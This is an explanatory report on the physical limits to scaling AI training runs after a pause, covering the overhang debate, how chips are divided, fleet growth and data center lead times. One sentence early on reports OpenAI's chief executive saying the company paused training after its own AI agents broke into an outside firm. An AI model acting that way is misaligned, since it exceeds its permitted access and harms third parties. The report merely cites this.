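# Physical limits on how fast AI training can scale up after a pause

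## The dispute over a leap or a ramp, and the arithmetic of a training run

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips process the data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Developers measure the size of a run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest models first go through pre-training, a long stage in which they learn from large amounts of data. The later stages, called post-training, shape what a model can do. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so proposals to slow AI down usually target the largest runs.

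A pause is a period when a government forbids training runs above a set size, or developers choose to halt them, while other uses of chips may continue. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. It has since gained support inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had to pause its model training because its own AI agents broke into an outside firm, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

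What happens after a pause depends on how large the first new training runs can be compared with the trend, which is the run size developers would have reached by that date without the pause. In a leap, the first large run closes most of the gap to the trend, while in a ramp the gap closes over several runs or never closes. The difference matters for safety because small steps let researchers find one model's faults before a much stronger model arrives.

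### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Most proposals would restrict training runs above a certain size. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander summarized a 2023 debate among forecasters and AI-risk researchers and found some agreement on this approach, under which governments would ban models that used more training compute than a reference such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal or come under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a global "pause button", also targets only frontier runs above agreed thresholds.

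*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design, in which states would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes a pause in which companies must spend all of their compute on inference for outside customers, that is, on running finished models. This leaves no chips for frontier training, and any chip without a customer stands idle. Companies still earn revenue, their engineers can still make inference cheaper, and they could stockpile data for later training. The group also describes a milder rule, in which 70 percent of compute serves outside customers, 25 percent goes to safety research that companies must publish, and 5 percent remains for improving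 capabilities. IFP, a think tank, has a related idea of "pacing", in which policy would reward companies for moving chips and staff from automated AI research to inference and new applications if that research becomes too risky.

Unless a pause also covers research and hardware, four activities that affect the first training run afterwards will continue. Factories make chips, and builders put up data centers and connect them to power. Developers serve customers with existing models, and the revenue pays for more chips. Researchers look for better methods, though they have fewer large models to try them on.

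If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a country that breaks it later can catch up with its rival faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an agreement in which two rival countries stop advancing while their compute doubles every six months. In this scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it broke the agreement on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, even though the gap in capability had not changed. These figures come from assumed inputs, but the mechanism requires only that the supply of chips keeps growing while training is halted.

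### The dispute

During a pause, an overhang accumulates. The overhang is how large a training run developers could quickly move to once the rules permit it, as a multiple of the largest run before the pause. The jump factor is the increase they actually make, calculated as the size of the first large run after the pause divided by the size of the largest run before it.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued against an indefinite pause, warning that capabilities could "jump up almost overnight" when it ended because developers could suddenly put all their compute into training. He expected a longer pause to cause a larger jump. He also warned that a society that foresaw the jump might hesitate to end the pause, and might extend it repeatedly or lift it only very slowly.

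On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the worry that even a six-month pause could end in a leap. AI improves because people find better algorithms and chips get faster and cheaper. A pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, he wrote, but would not slow hardware progress at all. When it ended, the companies would all rush to use the hardware progress they had missed, and several months of gradual improvement would arrive as "one giant jump". Alexander presented this as an objection to a simple, short pause, but he was open to a pause with better timing or with regulation attached.

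Nora Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys would grow at least 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. It had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and most pause proposals did not restrict chip research. She thought lifting the pause in stages would not fully solve the problem, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

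However, her rate is slow compared with the growth of training runs. It yields a factor of about 1.7 over two years and about 1.15 over six months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, estimates that training compute has lately grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 25 in two years. Cheaper chips account for little of that growth, so most of it has to come from developers buying more chips, giving more of them to one run, or running them for longer. A large jump after a short pause is therefore possible only if developers kept accumulating chips or can divert many from other work.

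Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), reduced the disagreement to two simple models. In the catch-up model, a developer returns to the underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the resumption model, growth restarts at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the developer permanently two years behind. If training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the jump factor after two years is 25 in the catch-up model and near 1 in the resumption model. Stein-Perlman placed the truth "somewhere in the middle" and said he did not know where.

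A jump factor between these extremes converts into a delay. On a trend of 5x a year, each factor of 5 is worth 12 months, so the developer's lag behind the trend after a 24-month pause is

lag in months = 24 − 12 × log₅(jump factor).

A jump factor of 5 leaves a lag of 12 months, and a factor of 10 leaves about 7. Whether "leap" or "ramp" fits better also depends on the scale used. A factor of 5 is half of the way to 25 in orders of magnitude but only a sixth of the way in FLOP, so the jump factor is more informative than either label.

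Stein-Perlman expected a smaller jump than Belrose did. He doubted that the price of compute was limiting the largest runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on training a language model and the highest spending had only recently passed ten million. He guessed that returns fall off sharply once a run exceeds its predecessors by more than a couple of orders of magnitude, or that training is so hard to parallelize across a very large cluster that the run would take years. Either obstacle would remain after a pause, even if chips became cheaper.

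He also argued that AI progress feeds further progress. It brings in revenue, investment, talent and data, and it produces tools that speed up research. Developers also learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A developer that pauses loses some of these benefits, so it resumes below the old curve. The size of the loss depends on the kind of pause. A pause that still allows inference preserves the revenue from existing models and the data on how people use them, but it cuts off the new capabilities that attract investors and the experience of running larger jobs.

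They also disagreed about what a delay is worth. Stein-Perlman would have accepted a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, because he gave more weight than Belrose did to the total time before powerful AI. He tentatively attributed this to being more pessimistic than she was about the success of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and more optimistic that the alignment research being done at the time would prove useful for powerful AI. He also noted that a pause might last until algorithmic progress alone had produced powerful AI, in which case nobody would ever use the overhang. But he wrote to Alexander that relying on this was risky, because the United States might see China catching up and end the pause early.

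The worry has persisted since the 2023 debate. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Gan also formally models an intermediate case, in which the speed of progress depends on the square root of research compute, multiplied by a term that rises as AI models improve and help with the research. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the developer pauses, so its square root doubles every twelve. Without a pause, the stretch of progress in the model takes 18 months. If the developer pauses for the first 12 months, it restarts with four times the compute and twice the research speed it had at the start, and finishes at about month 23. The 12-month pause therefore delays the finish by about five months, although the first milestone after the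 restart comes a full year late.

That result falls between Stein-Perlman's two models, closer to the catch-up model. But Gan takes the growth of compute as given and assumes that the developer resumes at its old research share on the first day, with all the new chips available. Gan doesn't address whether those chips exist, have power and can work on one run. And the model tracks capability, which can rise without any single run getting larger.

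There is little historical evidence for a leap. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then jumped back to its earlier trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when war broke out. Engines kept improving, especially jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite regain its earlier trend. The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang, but progress there had stalled for technical reasons, not because of an outside event.

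As explanations, Heninger suggested that temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave other rules behind, and that investors and skilled people drift away while the bans last. AI is the only market for Google's TPUs and one of the main markets for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, so a halt to AI would probably slow progress in chips too. He concluded that growth at the old rate or slower was more likely than catch-up.

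This is a fair reason not to treat a leap as the default, but it is weaker for a pause that stops only training. Heninger had in mind a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, whereas a pause that permits inference would leave chip makers with many paying customers, much as jet engine makers had aircraft to supply. Training runs are also unusual because a developer with spare chips can enlarge one simply by assigning them to it. We cannot tell from historical curves how much larger a run could get this way.

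### The size of a run

The compute of a training run is the product of five quantities:

compute = installed fleet × run share × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration.

The installed fleet is all the AI chips a developer has powered and running. Since chips differ, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations a second at peak. The run share is the fraction of the fleet that works on the largest training run. The rest serves customers, runs experiments or trains smaller models. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs.

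The size of a training run depends on a developer's total compute and on the share that the run gets. Epoch AI notes that even if a developer's total compute grew more slowly, its training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years if it gave training a larger share. A developer could also use more chips than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest might be for rent.

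Each physical limit acts on a particular factor. The values in the table belong to a hypothetical developer on the eve of a pause.

| Factor | Value before the pause | What limits its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Installed fleet | 1 million H100-equivalents | The supply of chips, and the lead time of data centers and power |
| Run share | 20 percent | Other work that needs the same chips, and the number of chips that can work on one run |
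| Peak speed per chip | 1e15 operations a second | Constant by definition: a faster chip counts as several H100-equivalents |
| Utilization | 35 percent | Communication between chips, and hardware failures |
| Duration | 100 days | The cost of finishing late with an outdated design |

Lead time here means the time from the decision to add capacity until the developer can use it. Training duration also matters. Epoch AI found that it has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020 for frontier language models.

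The formula leaves out trial runs and safety tests. These use some chips, but they mainly affect how soon a full-size run can begin and how many intermediate sizes come before it. The formula also leaves out better methods, because they change what a model can do with a given amount of compute.

The jump factor is the product of the increases in each factor. A developer that doubled its fleet during the pause and also doubled its run share would have a jump factor of 4. A cap on the number of chips in one run limits fleet and share together, so once a run has reached the cap, a larger fleet adds no chips to it.

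### The hypothetical developer

With 1 million H100-equivalents and a run share of 20 percent, the developer uses 200,000 of them for its largest run. At 35 percent utilization, they perform 7e19 operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run comes to about 6e26 FLOP.

The scale of the hypothetical fleet is realistic, if somewhat dated. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer, a publication on AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. On the assumptions above, 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 165 days to complete that run. The hypothetical fleet is roughly twice the size of OpenAI's in early 2025, and its largest run is a little over half the size of the 1e27 FLOP run.

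Without the 24-month pause, the developer's largest training run would have grown 5x a year, or 25x in total, to about 1.5e28 FLOP. The 5x rate is an assumption based on earlier growth. No public estimates exist for this period because the developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 do not disclose how much compute they used. At 4x a year, the run would have grown only 16x in total, and at 3x a year, only 9x.

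In 2023, Stein-Perlman asked whether a leading developer that wanted to do a training run of 1e28 FLOP could do it quickly without wasting most of the extra compute. The hypothetical developer faces nearly the same question when its pause ends. If the share of its fleet used for the run, the utilization and the duration all stay the same, a run as large as the trend predicts requires a fleet of 25 million H100-equivalents, with 5 million of them training a single model.

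## Moving chips already installed into training

The fastest way to enlarge a training run needs no construction. A developer takes chips that serve customers or run experiments and assigns them to the run. The gain has a ceiling, because a run cannot use more than the whole installed fleet. If the largest run before the pause had a run share s, and the fleet grew by a factor g during the pause, the number of chips in the run can grow at most by

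ceiling = (1 ÷ s) × g.

A hypothetical developer that used 20 percent of its chips for a training run could make the run up to 5 times as large without adding chips. If its fleet had also doubled, the run could be up to 10 times as large. Both figures assume that utilization and the length of the run stay the same and that all the chips can work on one run.

### How developers divide their compute

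Developers divide their compute among inference, experiments and other research, and the final training runs that produce the models they release. They rarely disclose what share goes to final training runs, but financial filings and press reports allow a rough estimate.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research (including final training runs) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research had the larger share a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40.

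In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill, down from 44 percent a year earlier, according to figures from its IPO prospectus reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its model, Claude, and the rest went to free public access.

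Final training runs are a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. The error bars are wide because Denain and Wu had to assume a utilization rate and an hourly chip price to convert each model's FLOP into dollars. They caution that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

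If OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its research compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, then with research at half of the total, they used about 5 percent of the company's compute over the year. That figure is a share of a year's compute rather than a run share, so it doesn't imply a ceiling of 20. The hypothetical developer's largest run occupies 20 percent of the fleet for 100 days, which is 5.5 percent of the year's chip time if the fleet stays the same size. A run share of 20 percent therefore fits the evidence if one run accounted for most of the final training. If OpenAI spread the 5 percent over several models at different times, its largest run was smaller and its ceiling higher.

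Developers have passed up chances to raise the run share. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pre-training run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025. He called this "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments. By one estimate, inference alone took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI instead released GPT-5, which used less pre-training compute than its predecessor and got its gains from post-training. Competitive pressure to raise the run share might be stronger after a pause, when several developers restart at once, but customers and experiments would still need chips.

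### How fast fleets grow

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4x a year. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt.

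Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's fleet at about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with a median estimate of 1.19 million at the end of 2025. The implied growth of 5.7x in one year is unreliable because the first figure comes from reported cloud spending and the second relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's compute spending has grown more slowly, by 4x a year according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers' fleets ranged from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI, so the hypothetical fleet of 1 million is a typical size for a large developer.

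Total chip supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The leading developers can outgrow this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't all do so for long. If five developers together used 40 percent of the world's compute and grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would need all of it after two years. For a 24-month pause, 4x a year is therefore a high estimate, which gives a factor of 16 over the whole pause, and 2.5x is a more cautious one, which gives a factor of about 6.

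Much of this growth would continue during a pause because developers commit to capacity long before it arrives. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so contracts signed before a pause would determine much of its fleet's growth through the first year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the company's total commitments at $542 billion or more. Its agreements with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, and it can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it.

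Anthropic is committed to paying billions of dollars for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell during a pause, the developer would be paying for idle chips and would sign fewer new compute contracts, which would slow its fleet's growth later. But it could move the idle chips into training on the first day after the pause without losing revenue.

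### What reassignment takes

A developer can reassign only the chips it controls. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some models on their own cloud services and sell access to them. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move this capacity to research. Such services made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and excluding that share from a fleet like the hypothetical one would lower the ceiling from 5 to 4.5. For OpenAI, the corresponding Microsoft capacity may have equaled up to a quarter of its own fleet, but Epoch AI leaves it out of the 1.7 million.

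Companies that rent out chips can also take them back for their own training. SpaceX uses its Colossus data centers both to train its Grok models and to serve outside customers. It states in its prospectus, in a passage highlighted by Willison (2026), that either side can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. According to Tom's Hardware, this right begins only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. From then on, SpaceX could reclaim a large block of chips for its own training about three months after deciding to. Anthropic would lose the same number of chips, so SpaceX's jump factor could rise while Anthropic's falls.

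For chips that a developer does control, the main cost of moving them into training is lost revenue. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08. At that quarter's rate, taking every chip away from customers for a 100-day run would cost nearly $13 billion in sales, and more if some customers never came back. The chips available for training would grow by a factor of at most 1.4, because serving customers takes only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute. Most of the chips that could be moved into a larger run are used for experiments and internal work. If the hypothetical developer divided its fleet as Anthropic does, it could raise the share of its compute used for the run from 20 to 66 percent, a factor of 3.3, without taking any chips from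 customers.

A pause would probably change that division. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has, so a developer would quickly find paying customers for chips released from training. Under the strict pause the AI Futures Project describes, every working chip serves outside customers. After such a pause, a developer would have to take chips away from customers just to restore the share it previously used for training runs.

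Hardware can also limit the gain from moving chips into training. In serving, many small groups of chips handle separate requests, and each group can work at its own pace. In a conventional training run, the chips work through each step together and exchange results before the next, so a slow chip or connection holds up the others. H100-equivalents don't reflect these differences because Epoch AI calculates them only from a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H800, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and network bandwidth, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilization for it, between 15 and 35 percent in pre-training. If the hypothetical developer's enlarged run reached 20 percent utilization instead of 35, a ceiling of 5 would fall to about 2.9.

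New chips are also improving faster at serving than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6x. A developer's customer business can therefore grow faster than the size of the training run its chips could support. Serving chips are still useful in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running the model to produce attempts for scoring.

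Mixing generations of chips causes a related problem. Tom's Hardware, citing a report from the brokerage Mirae Asset, said that xAI moved its main training work to Colossus 2, which has a single chip generation. Colossus 1 has three, which made it poorly suited to training, and the company rented it out for inference. This is the brokerage's analysis, and commercial reasons may also have mattered. A fleet that grew throughout a long pause would contain several generations too. But if it quadrupled each year for two years, chips from before the pause would make up only a sixteenth of it, and the developer could leave them out of the run without losing much computing power.

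Software determines how easily work can move between types of chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its system for assigning work to these chips took what the company calls "years of significant investment". Anthropic now treats its compute as one shared pool for all its work, so moving chips between uses should be routine. Its contracts allow this too. Anthropic announced that up to 5 gigawatts of new Amazon capacity would both train and run Claude. But part of that agreement expands inference in Asia and Europe, where chips may be too far from the rest to join the same training run. A developer without such software would first have to adapt its training programs to each type of chip.

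Reported times cover only parts of the process. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the wait for rented GPUs was close to zero for orders below $30 million. Google Cloud took reservations between six hours and three days ahead. Those orders cover hundreds or a few thousand GPUs, far fewer than a frontier run needs. The clearest figure for a very large block is the 90 days' notice in SpaceX's contracts. No developer appears to have published how long it takes to move hundreds of thousands of its own chips from serving to training. Days or weeks seem plausible with a shared pool and suitable hardware, and a developer that knew when the pause would end could prepare in advance.

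### Gan's replay identity

As a fleet grows, a developer needs a smaller share of it to do the same work. Gan formalizes this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* as the "replay identity". Suppose compute starts at K₀ and grows at a constant rate G, so that it equals K₀e^(Gt) after a time t. Without a pause, the developer would have given research a constant share x. If it starts a time t late and gives research only the share x·e^(−Gt), its research compute at a time u after the restart is

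x·e^(−Gt) × K₀e^(G(t+u)) = x × K₀e^(Gu).

The right-hand side is the research compute the developer would have had at the same stage without the delay. Growth during the pause exactly offsets the cut in the share, so the developer reaches every milestone t late.

In Gan's example, compute quadruples each year and research would normally take half of it. After a one-year delay, e^(−Gt) is one quarter, so one eighth of the fleet can do the work that half of it would have done a year earlier. After a two-year delay, one thirty-second is enough. Gan uses the identity to calculate how much compute a pause could free for safety research. In one version, the developer uses all its compute for safety in the first year, then follows its original development path with one eighth of its compute and gives the other seven eighths to safety. Customers get no compute until development is complete.

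A developer that kept its old research share would restart with four times as much research compute as the replay uses. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would work twice as fast and finish at about month 23, while the replay takes until month 30. The replay would therefore happen only if a developer accepted a smaller research share or a regulator imposed one. A competitive developer would have little reason to cut its share after a pause that had already put it behind.

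The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical developer's largest run. If the developer's fleet grows 4x a year for two years, it reaches 16 million H100-equivalents. A replay would use the same 200,000 chips as before, now 1.25 percent of the fleet, and the jump factor would be 1. If the developer kept its run share at 20 percent, the run would use 3.2 million chips and the jump factor would be 16. The developer would then be only about three months behind a 5x trend, by the lag formula.

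Gan's model leaves out construction, networking and the length of a run, so it is less informative about a single run than about research as a whole. It measures total research compute, so a thousand small experiments count the same as one large run that uses the same total number of operations.

### A growing fleet and a frozen one

The benefit of waiting disappears if a pause also freezes construction. The growth rate G is then zero, e^(−Gt) stays at 1, and the developer needs its full pre-pause share to repeat its old path. Gan calibrates the model with a pause of this kind, in which compute stays constant for 12 months and development then follows its original course a year late. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, the fleet keeps growing during the pause.

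A freeze would also have to cover chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. If it didn't, a fleet growing 4x a year would still grow by a factor of 1.2 to 2 after the freeze as those chips were switched on. This range follows from Epoch AI's assumption that chips begin operating between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells them.

The table gives the jump factor for the hypothetical developer after 24 months, assuming utilization and duration stay the same. The last row shows the maximum, when the developer uses its whole fleet for one run.

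| Run share after the pause | Fleet frozen | Fleet grows 2.5x a year | Fleet grows 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, as before | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 16 | 40 |
| 100 percent (the ceiling) | 5 | 31 | 80 |

The trend is at 1.5e28 FLOP. With a frozen fleet, a developer that put every chip into the training run, abandoning its customers and experiments, would reach only 3e27 FLOP, 12 months behind the trend. With a growing fleet, the largest possible run is about 1.9e28 FLOP at the slower growth rate and 4.8e28 at the faster one, so the number of installed chips would not prevent a full return to the trend. Returning to it would take 80 percent of the fleet at the slower rate and about 31 percent at the faster one.

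That 80 percent also makes it doubtful that the trend can continue. If fleets grow only 2.5x a year, a developer that never paused would have to double the share of its fleet used for a run each year to keep its runs growing 5x, going from 20 to 80 percent in two years. It would then have almost no chips left to reassign, and its runs could grow little faster than its fleet unless they became longer or more efficient. A developer that paused could still reassign its chips, which would give it a one-time chance to catch up somewhat with rivals that had already reassigned theirs.

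## The time needed to build, power and equip new data centers

If the hypothetical developer's fleet grows to 16 million H100-equivalents during a 24-month pause, all of the new chips will need buildings with power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts (MW) to run them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). At that ratio, 16 million would need 13 gigawatts (GW), about as much as all the sites in Epoch AI's database had in September 2026, according to a copy published by Globaia (2026). Newer chips will need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI (2026) expects a site in Shackelford County, Texas, to have about twice as much computing power per watt by late 2028. With such chips the developer would need about 6 GW, which would still mean building several of the largest data centers ever for one company within two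 years.

### From land to a working cluster

A data center project starts with land, permits and a source of power. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) treats a project as high-risk until it has secured at least two of the three. The article was written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. According to the article, more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center.

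Builders then put up the shell, meaning the walls and roof, and install electrical and cooling equipment. Technicians bring in racks of chips, connect them to a network and test the whole system, a stage called commissioning.

Much of this work can overlap. A developer can order transformers before construction starts, and crews can build a power plant or grid line at the same time as the data center's shell. On a large campus, one building can open while crews lay the foundations of the next. Developers also have to order chips early. Epoch AI estimates that the wait for a purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs is roughly half a year.

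But the racks need a roof over them, and nobody can run them without power and cooling. Epoch AI builds this into the way it estimates opening dates from satellite images. It assumes that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networking. If cooling or power is still missing by then, it postpones the date until there is evidence of both. The estimate is therefore

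first operation = the latest of (roof + 150 days, cooling in place, power in place).

Construction, power and equipment have each delayed data centers. The first building at a Microsoft site in San Antonio was finished before its substation, which Epoch AI believes is why it didn't begin operating until July 2024. At the campus Amazon is building for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, crews were still installing generators and cooling around two buildings that already had full roofs, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

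The interior work can also take longer than the shell. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer with no earlier US data centers, planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site in New Jersey in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed its progress on satellite images. The shell went up very fast, but late deliveries delayed the project by two months, and the mechanical and electrical systems took far longer than the building. Half the capacity was ready around October, and the rest in January or February 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry.

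### Build times and the forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI tracks when each large site begins visible land clearing or construction, when it first shows signs of operation, and when its total facility power reaches 1 GW. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the time from the start of land clearing or construction to 1 GW at between 1 and 3.6 years. GlobeSt, a property news site, gave nearly the same range in January 2026, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

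These ranges included sites still under construction. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site did not pass 1 GW until mid-June 2026, about 15 and a half months later.

Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026, so we can now check its forecasts. The forecasts refer to facility power, which includes cooling, while Epoch AI's current rankings give IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) takes facility power to be about 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. The outcomes below use these factors.

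| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.9 GW in late November |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.95 GW in late November |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | By about November 2026, at 1.15 GW |

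None of the five sites reached 1 GW on time. Three were two to four months late, and two still seemed to be short of it in November, but Epoch AI says that about one in five of its IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so those two may already have reached it. Prometheus does seem to have stalled. In June, Epoch AI expected it to grow from about 760,000 H100-equivalents to a million by October, but in late November still put it at 770,000. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin nearly met its forecast. Its first phase was due to open in March 2026, and Epoch AI counted it as operational in mid-April.

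Others have reported much larger delays. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 would open late or not at all (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, and about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW pipeline missed commitments to open by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* described satellite evidence of delays at 40 percent of AI data center sites, though OpenAI and Oracle denied that their own projects were delayed.

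Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute Sightline's count, arguing that it relies too much on publicly announced projects, many of which never had financing, equipment orders or a grid connection. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent over the preceding six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, but the five sites above fit its view fairly well. Large projects that have money and equipment tend to be delayed by months, and few are cancelled. A four-month delay still matters to a developer that wants to train on the first day after a pause.

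### How Colossus was ready in 122 days

The best-known exception to long build times is xAI's first Colossus data center, also in Memphis. xAI had it running in 122 days after being given an estimate of two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s.

xAI retrofitted an existing warehouse for this cluster, although OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes it as "erected from scratch". The 122 days therefore don't include building the shell, which would perhaps have added a year of work. They cover roughly the stage for which Epoch AI assumes 150 days at any site, though xAI also had to bring in much of the power and cooling in that time. The company may have used gas turbines before it had permits for them, to get power quickly.

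Other fast projects also had a head start. Colossus 2 began with land clearing next to an existing building, and its first 239 MW were ready in under eight months. Prometheus started as an ordinary data center in 2017, and Meta did not shift it to AI until early 2025. A developer could get a similar head start after a pause by buying suitable buildings beforehand. Those buildings would still need power, and a warehouse rarely has hundreds of megawatts available.

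### Do lead times grow with size?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for more compute at different levels of investment. It estimated that the world would need new chip factories if a developer's spending on compute reached $300 billion.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
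| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI derived the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expected longer lead times to slow the growth of compute, partly because investors want to see returns on one stage before they pay for the next. If spending kept growing at its 2025 pace, a developer would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

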